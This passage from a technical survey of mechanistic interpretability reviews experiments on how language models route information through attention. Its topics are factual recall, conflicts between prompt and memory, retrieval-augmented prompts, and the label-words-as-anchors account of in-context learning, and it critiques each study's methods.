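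Blocking the last position's entry for itself in the last nine layers of the first-generation Mamba raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this strange result. It is hard to explain as the removal of a particular piece of information, and it suggests that the block can push these models into unusual states.

### Models that mix attention with recurrence

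Many current open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, are hybrids that combine a few ordinary attention layers with a larger number of recurrent layers, which carry a state as Mamba does. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how such models look up information in a prompt. Their prompts list eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and then ask for the value of one key.

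In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention in layer 19 does the main lookup, and the three recurrent layers before it determine which key it looks up. Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those three layers at the last position from a prompt about one key into a run on a prompt about another. The model then gave the first key's value in 99% of cases. When they removed the output of these layers at every position, layer 19's attention to the correct key-value pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated.

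Information in a hybrid can also take a route that avoids attention, which attention knockout would miss. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that the recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer can retrieve information from their own states. Replacing these states with ones that held a different answer made that answer more likely in all four models. Leaving out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token increased the effect, so the effect did not depend on that layer.

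Both studies concern information given in the prompt. It is still an open question whether hybrids recall a fact learned in training, such as who owns Beats Music, by the route found in GPT-2.

### Other languages

*Paths Not Taken* tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's main religion or a musician's instrument. The knockout used windows of six layers. For the relation, it blocked attention only to the words that name it, such as "religion". The drops for the subject and the relation appeared in layers 10 to 20 of 28, in both English and non-English prompts.

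The model was much less accurate outside English, however, with only 21.3% of answers correct. Vocabulary projection at the last position gives some idea of why. When the model answers a Japanese prompt correctly, the English answer typically reaches the top of the ranking around layer 21, and the Japanese answer overtakes it in the last few layers. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the right English word was on top at layer 21, so the model had apparently recalled the fact but failed to translate it. In the other 78.3%, it wasn't on top, which suggests that recall had failed.

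That second inference is less secure, because 123 of the 508 correct answers also lacked the right English word at layer 21. The model can evidently answer correctly without a visible English stage at that layer, so some of the errors in the larger group may have had another cause.

The researchers partly repaired each failure by adding a vector at the last position. One vector was the average difference between the model's vectors on translation prompts and on recall prompts. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of correct English words that became correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. To strengthen recall, they took an average vector from prompts with five solved examples, doubled it, and added it at layer 3. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst.

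Neither vector was specific to a language or a relation, so they could hardly have supplied the missing facts. The model must have stored many facts that it failed to use. However, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than the vectors. The vectors are therefore more useful as evidence about the failure than as a way to get better answers.

### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

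A prompt can also contain a false answer for the model to copy. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", based on facts that the model got right without the false statement. When the false statement was included, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the true answer in only 4% of cases and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia in 30%.

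Projecting each head's output at the last position to words shows which answer the head favours. The main heads that favour "Google" attend to the word "Google" and copy it. The most important heads that favour "Apple" also attend mainly to "Google", and they favour "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google". If the true answer came from the subject, one would expect them to attend to "iPhone" instead. In the smallest GPT-2, two such heads in layers 10 and 11 account for almost 70% of the heads' total contribution against the false answer. Removing both reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

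Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the suppression by multiplying these heads' attention weights on the false answer by five. They did this after the softmax so that the other weights stayed the same. Changing two weights in GPT-2 raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, and changing three in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%.

For "Apple" to become the top prediction once "Google" is suppressed, it must already have a high score, so the model is probably recalling the true fact while it copies the false one. A knockout would be hard to interpret, because blocking all attention from the last position to "Google" would disable both the heads that copy the word and the heads that suppress it. The measured change would be the net effect of losing both.

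More recent work suggests that the subject becomes more important when copying fails. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) added a vector to a Gemma model at the position of the false answer. In later layers the model attended less to that position and more to the subject, and its answer switched to the remembered fact. Adding the vector at the subject or at the last position didn't have this effect.

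How often a model repeats a false statement planted in its prompt also seems to depend on its architecture. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), nine models with attention repeated the falsehood on 91.1% of the 31-line prompts on average, compared with 52.9% for five state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. These figures measure only the models' answers, so they can't be used to identify the internal route that produced them.

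### When a passage supplies the answer

Many applications search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, studied how this changes recall in Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 write a short passage for each of 1,209 facts, with the answer appearing exactly once. They then used attention knockout to block what the last position could read:

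| What the last position cannot read | Fall in the answer's probability, Llama-2 | Fall in the answer's probability, Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, with no passage | 95% | nearly 60% |
| The subject in the question, with a passage | less than 5% | less than 5% |
| The answer in the passage | 20% | 25% |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the passage and make little use of memorized facts. The contrast between the first two rows is large, but the experiment's design weakens that conclusion. The prompt told the models to use the passage "and not prior knowledge", so the result may partly reflect that instruction. The passage also named the subject, and the block covered only the subject's tokens in the question, so the last position could still attend to the name in the passage.

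The drop in the last row is also smaller than one would expect if the models simply copied the answer, since blocking the answer's token left most of the probability intact. Some of it may have survived because words after the answer already carried information about it. In the example passage, "Dublin" comes just before "Ireland", which is a strong clue by itself. The models may also have used the remembered fact. Blocking the answer and every mention of the subject together would help separate these explanations, because if the models relied on memory, this should lower the probability far more than blocking the answer alone.

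Facts that the model can't have learned in training give a cleaner comparison. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested facts that appear only in the prompt, such as the name of a user's dog. The model read the answer from the position where the prompt stated it, and the subject's position held no copy of the answer. So attention still moves the answer to the last position, but it does so from where the answer was stated and without subject enrichment.

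### Stock phrases

Even without an answer in the prompt, a correct continuation need not come from a fact about a subject. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, can complete "From Wikipedia, the free" with "encyclopedia" because it has seen the phrase so often. An informal comparison of about 40 prompts used causal tracing to see whether this kind of recall happens at the same depth. In lower layers, restoring the vector at the one noised token helped most, and in higher layers restoring the one at the last position did. The changeover indicates roughly where the information moves from one to the other:

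| Type of prompt | Example, with the completion in italics | Layers of the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strings that are not ordinary English | .co.*uk* | about 7 to 13 |
| Stock phrases in English | From Wikipedia, the free *encyclopedia* | about 15 to 22 |
| Facts | The capital city of Wales is called *Cardiff* | about 25 to 35 |

The range for facts includes layer 32, where Meng and colleagues found the largest effect of attention at the last position in the same model. Transfer happens earlier for stock phrases, perhaps because the model can complete them from the identity of the preceding words, without first enriching the subject.

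The sample is small, though, and the prompt types differ in other ways. The factual prompts had more words between the noised token and the end, although distance made little difference in a few checks. GPT-2 XL also predicted the stock phrases with higher confidence, which could affect the depth too.

If the difference is real, it matters for how researchers choose prompts. A factual sentence may be so common that the model completes it as a stock phrase. Blocking attention to the subject around layer 30 would then have little effect, even though the answer is correct and the model needed the subject's words in earlier layers.

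### Conditions for the route

The evidence for the full route is strongest in ordinary transformers, mostly with eight billion parameters or fewer, that correctly complete a short factual prompt from memory. The prompt has to name a subject that the answer depends on. It can't contain a candidate answer or be so familiar that the model can continue it by rote. The late reading of the subject also appears in Mamba, and in five languages besides English in one Llama model.

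## Why were label words called anchors in in-context learning?

A few-shot prompt already contains every candidate answer, so the model doesn't have to recall one from memory. In the film-review prompt, it only has to work out from two demonstrations whether "Positive" or "Negative" fits the last review. Wang and colleagues proposed that the information it needs passes through the label words. In early layers, information from the first review collects at "Positive" and information from the second at "Negative". In later layers, the model uses the information at these two words to form its prediction at the last position. They named the label words anchors because, on this account, the demonstrations' information collects there before moving on.

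This account resembles the one Geva and colleagues gave for factual recall in the same year. In both, one token collects information that attention later carries to the last position. But "Music" gets most of its facts from the MLPs, while "Positive" can get information about the first review only by attending to the text before it. Blocking attention edges therefore tests the collecting step more directly for label words than for factual recall.

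### Scoring every attention edge

The idea came from a measurement that leaves the model unchanged. For each attention edge, Wang and colleagues computed a saliency score, which multiplies the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that falls as the model gives the correct label more probability. Geva and colleagues used a similar product for factual prompts, but they applied it to each token's vector instead of each edge. For the edge by which position $i$ reads from position $j$ in layer $\ell$, adding up the heads $h$ gives

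$$I_\ell(i,j) = \sum_h \left|\, \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}} \right|$$

The product estimates how much the loss would change if the weight fell to zero. In the earlier single-head example, the first position had the largest weight, 0.40, but its value contributed nothing towards "Apple". If we use the head's output instead of the loss, that edge scores 0.40 × 0 = 0, while the subject's edge scores 0.30 × 2.0 = 0.60. The head's output falls by exactly 0.60 when a researcher sets the subject's weight to zero after the softmax. In a whole model the estimate is only approximate, because later layers may respond differently to a large change than to a small one. The absolute value also removes the sign, so an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong label can score as high as one that helps.

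In practice, the gradient may add little to the attention weights. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compared saliency scores with plain attention weights on right and wrong answers to reasoning problems. The patterns were very similar after excluding the first token, which often gets a large weight as an attention sink. So saliency scores probably share some of the weaknesses of attention weights.

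Wang and colleagues then took three averages in each layer:

- Text to label covers the edges by which each label word reads from any earlier token.
- Label to last position covers the edges by which the last position reads from each label word.
- The third average covers all other edges.

They did this for GPT-2 on four datasets. The model had to classify film reviews by sentiment in SST-2 (two labels), questions by the type of answer expected in TREC (six), news articles by topic in AGNews (four) and short dialogues by emotion in EmoC (four). Each prompt had one demonstration per label, in random order. They used up to 1,000 test inputs per dataset and averaged the results over five random seeds.

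In early layers, the text-to-label average was high and the label-to-last average was low. In later layers, the label-to-last average became the largest of the three. Both were usually higher than the average for all other edges.

This comparison favours the label words, though. Take a 30-token prompt with label words at positions 10 and 20. The text-to-label average covers 9 + 19 = 28 edges, the label-to-last average covers two, and the third average covers the remaining 405, most of which probably do very little. If the last position relied as heavily on the two separators, their two edges would barely raise the third average. The result is evidence that label words matter more than a typical token, but other tokens could matter as much.

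*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) maps the scores of individual positions, which gives a finer picture of the later reading. In layer 14, chosen to represent the middle layers, the edges from the demonstrations' answers to the end of the prompt scored highest, both in a task that draws on stored knowledge and in one that sorts items into categories. In the knowledge task, later demonstrations also scored higher than earlier ones.

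### Cutting the label words off from the text

To test whether label words really gather information in early layers, Wang and colleagues blocked them from attending to any earlier token, in either the first five layers or the last five. They measured how far the model kept its label (label loyalty) and its five most probable words (word loyalty). The results are averages over the four datasets:

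| Where the label words are cut off | GPT-2, label loyalty | GPT-2, word loyalty | GPT-J, label loyalty | GPT-J, word loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 44.0% | 6.3% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| Last five layers | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Random labels would match a model's original answers on about 29% of prompts, averaged over datasets with two, six, four and four labels. A model that strongly prefers one label could match them more often by chance. So after attention was blocked in the early layers, GPT-2 retained little of its original choice, while GPT-J retained rather more.

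The damage persisted even though the label words could attend to the reviews again in GPT-2's remaining 43 layers.

Some of the damage may be unrelated to the content of the reviews. Two lists of five words that share one word have a word loyalty of 1/9, or 11%, so an average of 6.3% means that GPT-2's two lists had no word in common on at least 43% of prompts. The model had probably stopped treating these prompts as a series of labelled examples. The block stops the label words from attending to the template as well as the reviews, so the representation of "Positive" can't reflect that it comes after "Sentiment:". Bakalova and colleagues later raised the same problem with zeroing edges in general.

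GPT-J provides better evidence of lost content because it changed its label on 38% of prompts while still mostly giving the same kind of answer. Its word loyalty shows this consistency, since it corresponds to lists that share three or four of their five words.

Isolating random non-label words in the early layers did much less harm, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing early attention. But a random word in a review is an easy comparison because it has no fixed place in the template. Isolating separators, which do have a fixed place, would have been a stricter control.

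The near-perfect loyalty after the late block is less informative than it looks. Anything a label word gathers in the last five layers can affect the prediction only if the last position attends to that word in the few layers that remain, and what it gathers in the final layer can't affect the prediction at all. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of blocked layers, the harm grew much more at the start of the model than at the end. They didn't move a window through the middle of the model as Geva and colleagues did, so this experiment doesn't show where the gathering stops. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into its label token, which suggests that the gathering continues well beyond layer 5.

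Words like "Positive" already have a meaning, so they could be important just because they indicate which answers are possible. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the labels with "A" and "B". GPT-2 and GPT-J then did about as well as random guessing, so the researchers used the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, which reached 83.0% accuracy on SST-2 with eight demonstrations per class. Isolating the label words in the first five layers again did more harm than isolating them in the last five or isolating other words.

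The model can learn only from the prompt that "A" stands for good reviews, so a list of possible answers is not enough for this task. The LLaMA experiment is therefore the most convincing evidence for gathering, although it covers only one model and one dataset.

### Does the last position read the labels?

For the later layers, Wang and colleagues examined whether the attention weights on the edges from the label words to the last position predict the model's answer. They did not run the matching test, which is to cut these edges, but later studies did.

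In each layer, they scored each label by summing the attention weights from the last position to its label word across all heads. They used AUC to measure how well these scores predicted the model's answer. For "Positive", this is the chance that a random prompt the model answers with "Positive" has a higher score for that label than a random prompt it answers differently. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores give 1. In the later layers of both models, the AUC averaged over the four datasets reached about 0.8, so the scores would put about four out of five such pairs in the right order.

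To show at what depth this signal builds up, they added the amounts by which each layer's AUC exceeds 0.5, and divided by the total for all $L$ layers:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{AUC}_i - 0.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} (\mathrm{AUC}_i - 0.5)}$$

In a three-layer model with AUCs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, $R_\ell$ would be 0, 0.25 and 1. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, $R_\ell$ stays near zero in the first few layers and rises mainly in the middle and later layers. The curves were similar for prompts with two demonstrations per class, and for LLaMA with "A" and "B" as the label words.

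Wang and colleagues conclude that the model extracts information from the label words in its later layers. But this evidence is much weaker than the blocking test, because attention to a label could result from the model's decision instead of causing it. Each head computes its query from the vector at the last position. If this vector already favors a positive answer by layer 30, because the last position has attended directly to the words of the reviews, its query in layer 35 may match the key at "Positive" just because both vectors are related to good reviews. The AUC in layer 35 would then be high even if the information the head took from the label had no effect on the answer. $R_\ell$ doesn't solve this problem, since it adds up correlations, not contributions to the prediction.

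### Changing how strongly the model reads each label

Anchor re-weighting, the first application Wang and colleagues built on the hypothesis, is a better test of the later reading because it changes the weights on these edges.

It starts from an analogy with logistic regression, a standard method for classification. They treat each head as a simple classifier that votes for each label in proportion to its attention to that label word. If the label words are at positions $p_1, \ldots, p_C$ and the last position is $N$, then

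$$\log \frac{\alpha_{N p_i}}{\alpha_{N p_C}} = \frac{q_N \cdot (k_{p_i} - k_{p_C})}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax divides both weights by the same sum, which cancels out of their ratio. Logistic regression has the same form, with the query as its input and the difference between the keys as its coefficients, but it also has a constant for each class. Wang and colleagues added this constant, $\beta_i$, in every head. In practice, they multiplied the attention weight on label $i$ by $e^{\beta_i}$ after the softmax, so the other weights stayed the same. A constant of 1.1, for example, triples the weight.

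They learned the constants from four extra labelled examples per class, without changing the model's own parameters. Each prompt still had one demonstration per class. They tested this only on GPT-2, because training with GPT-J was beyond their hardware:

| Dataset | Random guessing | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50.0% | 61.3% | 90.1% |
| TREC (questions) | 16.7% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
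| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0% | 73.3% | 81.9% |
| EmoC (emotions) | 25.0% | 15.4% | 41.6% |
| Average | 29.2% | 51.9% | 68.6% |

The extra examples alone don't explain the gain of 16.7 points. When Wang and colleagues put them in the prompt as additional demonstrations, average accuracy fell to 46.9%, although there was room for only three per class on AGNews. The constants are the same for every test input, so they couldn't supply information about a particular review. They could only strengthen or weaken existing differences in attention. So at least some heads must attend to the labels in a way that reflects the right answer, and the last position's attention to the labels can evidently change the model's prediction.

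It's harder to say how much the unmodified model depends on this reading. GPT-2 has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers, so SST-2 requires 2,400 constants, which Wang and colleagues fitted to eight examples. They didn't test whether constants on other edges would have helped as much. Simply correcting each label's final score might also have produced much of the gain, if the main problem was that GPT-2 was biased toward some labels regardless of the input.

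The EmoC result suggests that this was a large part of the problem. *SemEval-2019 Task 3* (Chatterjee, Narahari and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that 4,677 of the 5,509 dialogues in the final test set belong to the class "Others", meaning they are not happy, sad or angry. Always answering "Others" would therefore be right about 85% of the time. If Wang and colleagues' test inputs had the same proportions, a score of 15.4% means GPT-2 recognised at most 18% of the "Others" dialogues. Re-weighting raised its accuracy to 41.6%, still less than half of what always answering "Others" would achieve. The training examples were evenly divided between the classes, so the constants learned from them couldn't reflect how common "Others" is.

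The demonstrations may even have made GPT-2 perform worse. In *Implicit In-context Learning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the same model without demonstrations and got 37.9% on EmoC and 74.8% on SST-2, both well above what Wang and colleagues got with one demonstration per class. The comparison is rough because the templates differed slightly, for instance in the capitalisation of the labels. These two datasets account for more than four fifths of the total gain from re-weighting, so much of that gain may come from undoing harm rather than from making better use of the information in the demonstrations.

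### Discarding the rest of the demonstrations

The second application tests the whole account. If the label words hold the information the model needs from the demonstrations, it should be able to answer without the other words. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the label words don't depend on the test input. Wang and colleagues could therefore compute them once, save them for every layer, and place them in front of each new test input at the same layer. The model then processes the test input without the rest of the demonstrations.

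The label words' vectors alone turned out not to be enough for the model to do the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that it also needs the format to know what kind of answer should come at the end. They therefore kept the vectors at the template's words too, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:". For comparison, they gave the model the same label and template words as plain text, so that it computed their vectors without ever processing the reviews:

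| What remains of the demonstrations | GPT-2, accuracy | GPT-J, accuracy | GPT-J, label loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Saved vectors of label and template words | 45.0% | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| Label and template words as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% | 53.5% |

With the compressed prompts, GPT-J lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, though it changed its answer on about one prompt in nine. It ran about 1.8 times as fast on average. The speed-up was greatest on AGNews, where the demonstrations are longest at 151 tokens. On SST-2 they average only 18 tokens in total, so there was little to remove.

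The difference between the last two rows is more informative than the small loss from compression. Both versions contain the same words, but only the saved vectors come from a run in which the model also processed the reviews. Using the saved vectors raised the score by 14.8 points in GPT-J and 6.3 in GPT-2, so they must have contained useful information from the reviews.

It's less clear that the label words absorbed the information from the texts. The template includes the separators, which come right after each text and can attend to all of it. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 3 and Falcon models the separator represents the input text better than the label word does. The label vectors alone could therefore have failed because they lacked content as well as format.

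Random words also did better than the anchor hypothesis would suggest. Wang and colleagues kept the vectors of randomly chosen words from the prompt, equal in number to the label and template words. A typical selection left accuracy below 40%, but the best one reached 52.3% in GPT-J, only 3.3 points less than the anchors. Picking the best of several selections overstates how well random words do, and the best selection may include some label or template words. Even so, the vectors at other positions can apparently supply much of the information needed for the task in GPT-J.

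These comparisons also lack a baseline without any demonstrations, which makes the small loss in GPT-J hard to interpret. If the model could already answer most of the questions without demonstrations, keeping its accuracy would be easy. Li and colleagues later filled this gap using the official code for the compression method, with five demonstrations per class on most datasets:

| Model | No demonstrations | Compressed | Full demonstrations |
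|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (seven datasets) | 55.1% | 51.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-J (nine datasets) | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama 2, 7B (nine datasets) | 58.1% | 68.3% | 76.4% |

In Llama 2, compression kept a little over half of the 18.2 points that the demonstrations added. In GPT-J, it kept about two thirds of a much smaller gain. But on the four datasets Wang and colleagues used, GPT-J averaged 65.6% without demonstrations, 67.6% with compressed ones and 72.0% with full ones, so compression kept only about a third of the gain. In GPT-2, compressed demonstrations gave worse results than no demonstrations.

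The averages don't show how much the results differed between tasks. On TREC, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 50.0% without demonstrations to 77.5% with compressed ones, slightly above the 77.3% it reached with the full text. On SST-2, the full demonstrations raised its accuracy from 83.0% to 94.4%, but compressed ones left it at 83.3%. One possible reason is that TREC's labels, such as "Entity", are harder to guess without demonstrations, and the saved vectors still indicate which labels are possible. On SST-2, where Llama 2 already does well without demonstrations, it may benefit more from details of the reviews that the saved vectors don't preserve.

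*Anchor-based Large Language Models* (2024) took up the idea of label words as anchors. Ordinary text has no labels, so it trained language models to compress each stretch of text into specially designed anchor tokens. This is useful for shortening prompts, but it isn't evidence about models without such training, because nothing forces them to put the information into a few tokens.

### Predicting which labels the model confuses

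The last application uses the keys at the label words to explain errors. If two labels have nearly the same key, they get nearly the same score from every query. When their scores differ by 0.1, for example, one label's attention weight is only about 10% larger than the other's. The model should then often confuse the two labels.

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on the 500 test questions of TREC. Some differences between keys don't matter, because the queries hardly vary in that direction. They therefore found the ten directions in which the last position's queries vary most, measured the keys along these, and gave more weight to directions with more variation. Joining the results for all heads gives a vector $\hat{k}_i$ for each label. The predicted separation between two labels is the distance between their vectors, divided by the largest distance between any two:

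$$\text{separation}_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \hat{k}_i - \hat{k}_j \rVert}{\max_{s \neq t} \lVert \hat{k}_s - \hat{k}_t \rVert}$$

They compared this with how well the model's probabilities distinguish the two labels on questions that belong to either one, again measured by AUC. The keys correctly predicted that "Description" and "Entity" would be confused most. The keys also did reasonably well on the next most confused pairs, "Abbreviation" with each of these two labels.

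The agreement is what one would expect if the last position chooses between labels by comparing their keys. But Wang and colleagues judged it by the similarity of two heat maps covering 15 pairs of labels, on a dataset they chose because GPT-2 confuses some of its classes much more than others. The keys for "Description" and "Entity" could be close because both words are vague names for broad classes, while the model could confuse the two classes because their questions are hard to tell apart. A researcher could separate these explanations by moving the two keys further apart during a run and checking whether the model makes fewer mistakes.

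## Do the label words carry everything the examples contribute?

In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues cut the edges from the label words to the last position, and Llama 3 8B kept more than two fifths of the accuracy that the demonstrations had added. If the label words held everything the model needs from the demonstrations, the cut should have removed all of that gain. Wang and colleagues didn't run this test. Bakalova and colleagues later did the reverse, leaving only a few kinds of edge intact in Gemma-2 and measuring how much of the model's performance survived.

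### An extra stop at the separator

Cho and colleagues also treat the label words as an intermediate step, but they add a step before it. In the film-review prompt, the colon before "Positive" first gathers the content of the review. The word "Positive" then copies this content from the colon, so its vector holds both the label and a description of the review. The final colon gathers the content of the test review in the same way, then attends to the label words of similar reviews and copies their labels.

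To find out where a model represents a text, they compared its vectors with those of BGE M3, a model built to represent the meaning of whole texts. For each of 512 texts, they listed the 64 others with the most similar vectors in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap would be 12.5% by chance. It was largest at the separators, where it rose over about the first 28 of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers. It was smaller at the label words, even though reviews with the same label share a starting vector there and BGE M3 tends to place such reviews close together, which should raise the overlap.

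The heads that copy from separator to label don't seem specialised for the task. They attended to the separator just as strongly when the label was wrong, and tokens elsewhere in the prompt read from the token before them to a similar degree.

Similar vectors are no proof that the model uses them, so Cho and colleagues also cut the edges that each step needs. They gave Llama 3 8B four demonstrations from one of six classification datasets and set the chosen attention edges to zero, starting from the lowest layer. The model got 68.6% right with all edges intact and 50.7% without demonstrations, a difference of 17.9 points. Random guessing would give 32.5%. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

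| Edges cut | Lowest quarter of layers | Lowest half | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its separator | −5.0 | −15.8 | −30.6 |
| Test text to the last position | −13.9 | −21.1 | −28.4 |
| Demonstration separator to its label | −2.2 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Label to the last position | −5.1 | −10.0 | −10.2 |

Cutting the same number of randomly chosen edges cost 3.3 points at most, and usually less than one.

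### What gets past the label words?

When Cho and colleagues cut every attention edge from the labels to the last position, Llama 3 8B still got 58.3% right, 7.7 points more than without demonstrations. They had expected the two accuracies to match and concluded that the demonstrations must also help by other routes.

Some of those routes may still run through the labels. The cut stops only the final colon from attending to "Positive" and "Negative". The words of the test review, and the word "sentiment" just before the final colon, can still attend to them and pass the information on. So the gap is evidence against a single direct route, but weaker evidence that the information never passes through the label words.

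The same experiments suggest that much of the benefit remaining after cutting the edges from the labels to the last position doesn't come from information about which label to choose. With four demonstrations and up to six possible labels, some prompts contain no demonstration with the right label. The intact model got only 33.4% of these prompts right, because it tended to copy one of the wrong labels. The cut raised this to 56.4%, close to the 58.3% over all prompts. Falcon 7B showed the same pattern, with 56.7% and 59.4%. After the cut, then, accuracy depends little on whether the right label is in the prompt. The comparison is rough, since prompts without the right label come more often from datasets with many labels. But if the remaining benefit came from information about the right label, the two figures for each model should be further apart.

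The benefit that remains after cutting the label edges could reflect more general help from the demonstrations. Cho and colleagues found that the separators represented their texts better when more demonstrations came before them, so the model may represent the test review better. Demonstrations also show that a one-word judgement should come at the end. In Falcon 7B, no benefit remained, because the demonstrations added only 4.3 points and cutting the label edges removed 5.9.

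They list three possible bypasses:

- Several copies of the three-step process may run side by side, with different heads in one layer doing different steps.
- The last position's own description of the test review may reach the output matrix directly through the residual stream, without using the labels.
- Each separator has already produced a prediction for its own label, since a prompt with four demonstrations contains one with three. Later separators could copy these earlier predictions.

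The evidence for the second bypass is indirect. When they applied the output matrix to intermediate layers of Llama 3 8B on film reviews, accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect around layer 18. It was higher there than at the end of the model. But all three steps have run by that depth, so the answer could have come from the labels. They tested the third bypass separately by blocking all separators from reading one another in every layer. This lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, too little to account for the gap by itself.

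### Why is one cut worse than having no demonstrations?

Cutting the demonstration texts off from their separators left Llama 3 8B with 38.0% accuracy, below the 50.7% it reached with no demonstrations. The cut must have made the demonstrations harmful, because losing their information alone would have left accuracy at about the level reached without them.

When the right label was missing from the prompt, the cut lowered accuracy by 31.2 points, to 2.2%, far below random guessing. The model must therefore have nearly always chosen one of the labels in the prompt. Over all prompts, copying one of the four labels at random would give an accuracy of about 32.5% if the classes were equally common, not far from the observed 38.0%. Both accuracies are consistent with a model that copies labels with little regard to the test review.

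Cho and colleagues give a similar explanation. Separators that have received no information from the text all look alike, so later layers match the final colon with the earlier colons and copy whatever followed them. They take the result as a rebuttal of Wang and colleagues, because label words that collected the text directly would still have it after this cut, and the damage should be small.

The next knockout, which blocks attention from the label words to the separators, weakens that argument. If label words got information about the text only through the separators, this knockout should cause the same blind copying, but performance fell by only 3.4 points. Label words must therefore have another source. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies one in Qwen3-4B, where about twenty middle-layer heads attend from each label directly to the words of its own sentence.

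The two cuts also leave the model in different states. Blocking the label from reading the separator removes one use of the separator's vector, while blocking the separator from reading the text leaves a faulty vector that every later token can read. This faulty vector could make the model behave abnormally, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence of that risk. The random cuts are a poor control for this because they spread the damage across positions instead of emptying particular ones.

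The main alternative is that the separators pass on the text by several redundant routes, so that cutting any one does little. Cutting all the edges leading out of the separators at once would test this. If that lowered performance by far less than 30.6 points, most of the 30.6-point drop would be damage from the knockout itself.

### Which edges are enough?

Cho and colleagues cut an edge while leaving the rest of the model intact, which tests whether the edge is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. As with knockout and causal tracing, the two tests can give different results. An edge can be sufficient but unnecessary if another route also delivers the answer, or necessary but insufficient if the model has to combine information from both routes. The 10.2-point loss shows that the label edges matter, but it doesn't show how well the model could do with little besides them.

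Bakalova and colleagues tested whether a small set of edges between positions was sufficient by keeping those edges and replacing the keys and values on all the others with ones from a random-word prompt, as in their test of single edges. They used five tasks with short inputs and answers, such as "France" and "Paris", separated by a tab, with a line break after each pair.

The smallest set has three kinds of edge: from each input to its answer, from each answer to the last position, and from the test input to the last position. This is close to the anchor account. They call it the parallel circuit because the demonstrations don't interact. The larger circuits add edges between successive demonstrations, from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer. Capitalisation instead uses edges from each answer to all later answers. With ten demonstrations, the two-billion-parameter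 Gemma-2 gave these accuracies:

| Task | All edges | Parallel circuit | With links between demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | not needed |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The parallel circuit keeps at least 85% of the model's accuracy on the first three tasks but less than 60% on the last two. With the extra links, the circuits keep at least 90% on every task. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gains for capitalisation and capital cities are far too large to be explained by chance.

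The circuits chosen on this model also recovered at least 90% with ten demonstrations in the nine- and 27-billion-parameter versions. The parallel circuit did much better on capital cities in these larger versions, with 78% and 80%, against about 90% for the intact models. It did worse on capitalisation, with 16% and 34%. Larger models therefore don't generally depend less on links between demonstrations.

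A sufficient circuit isn't necessarily the one the intact model uses. For capital cities, adding edges from earlier inputs to later inputs raised the parallel circuit from 41% to 81%, but adding edges from earlier answers to later inputs instead raised it to 82%. Bakalova and colleagues chose the first set because it creates fewer paths and is easier to interpret. The experiment doesn't show how much the intact model relies on each set.

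The result also depends on what replaces the corrupted edges. For example, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* kept 67 attention heads at the last position of Qwen3-4B and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. When the averages came from ordinary text, the model lost its preference for the right label and the chosen heads did no better than random ones, but they clearly did better when the averages came from matching few-shot prompts. Bakalova and colleagues' random-word prompts likewise keep the template, so their circuits are sufficient only for a model that still receives the format through the other edges.

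### What travels along these edges?

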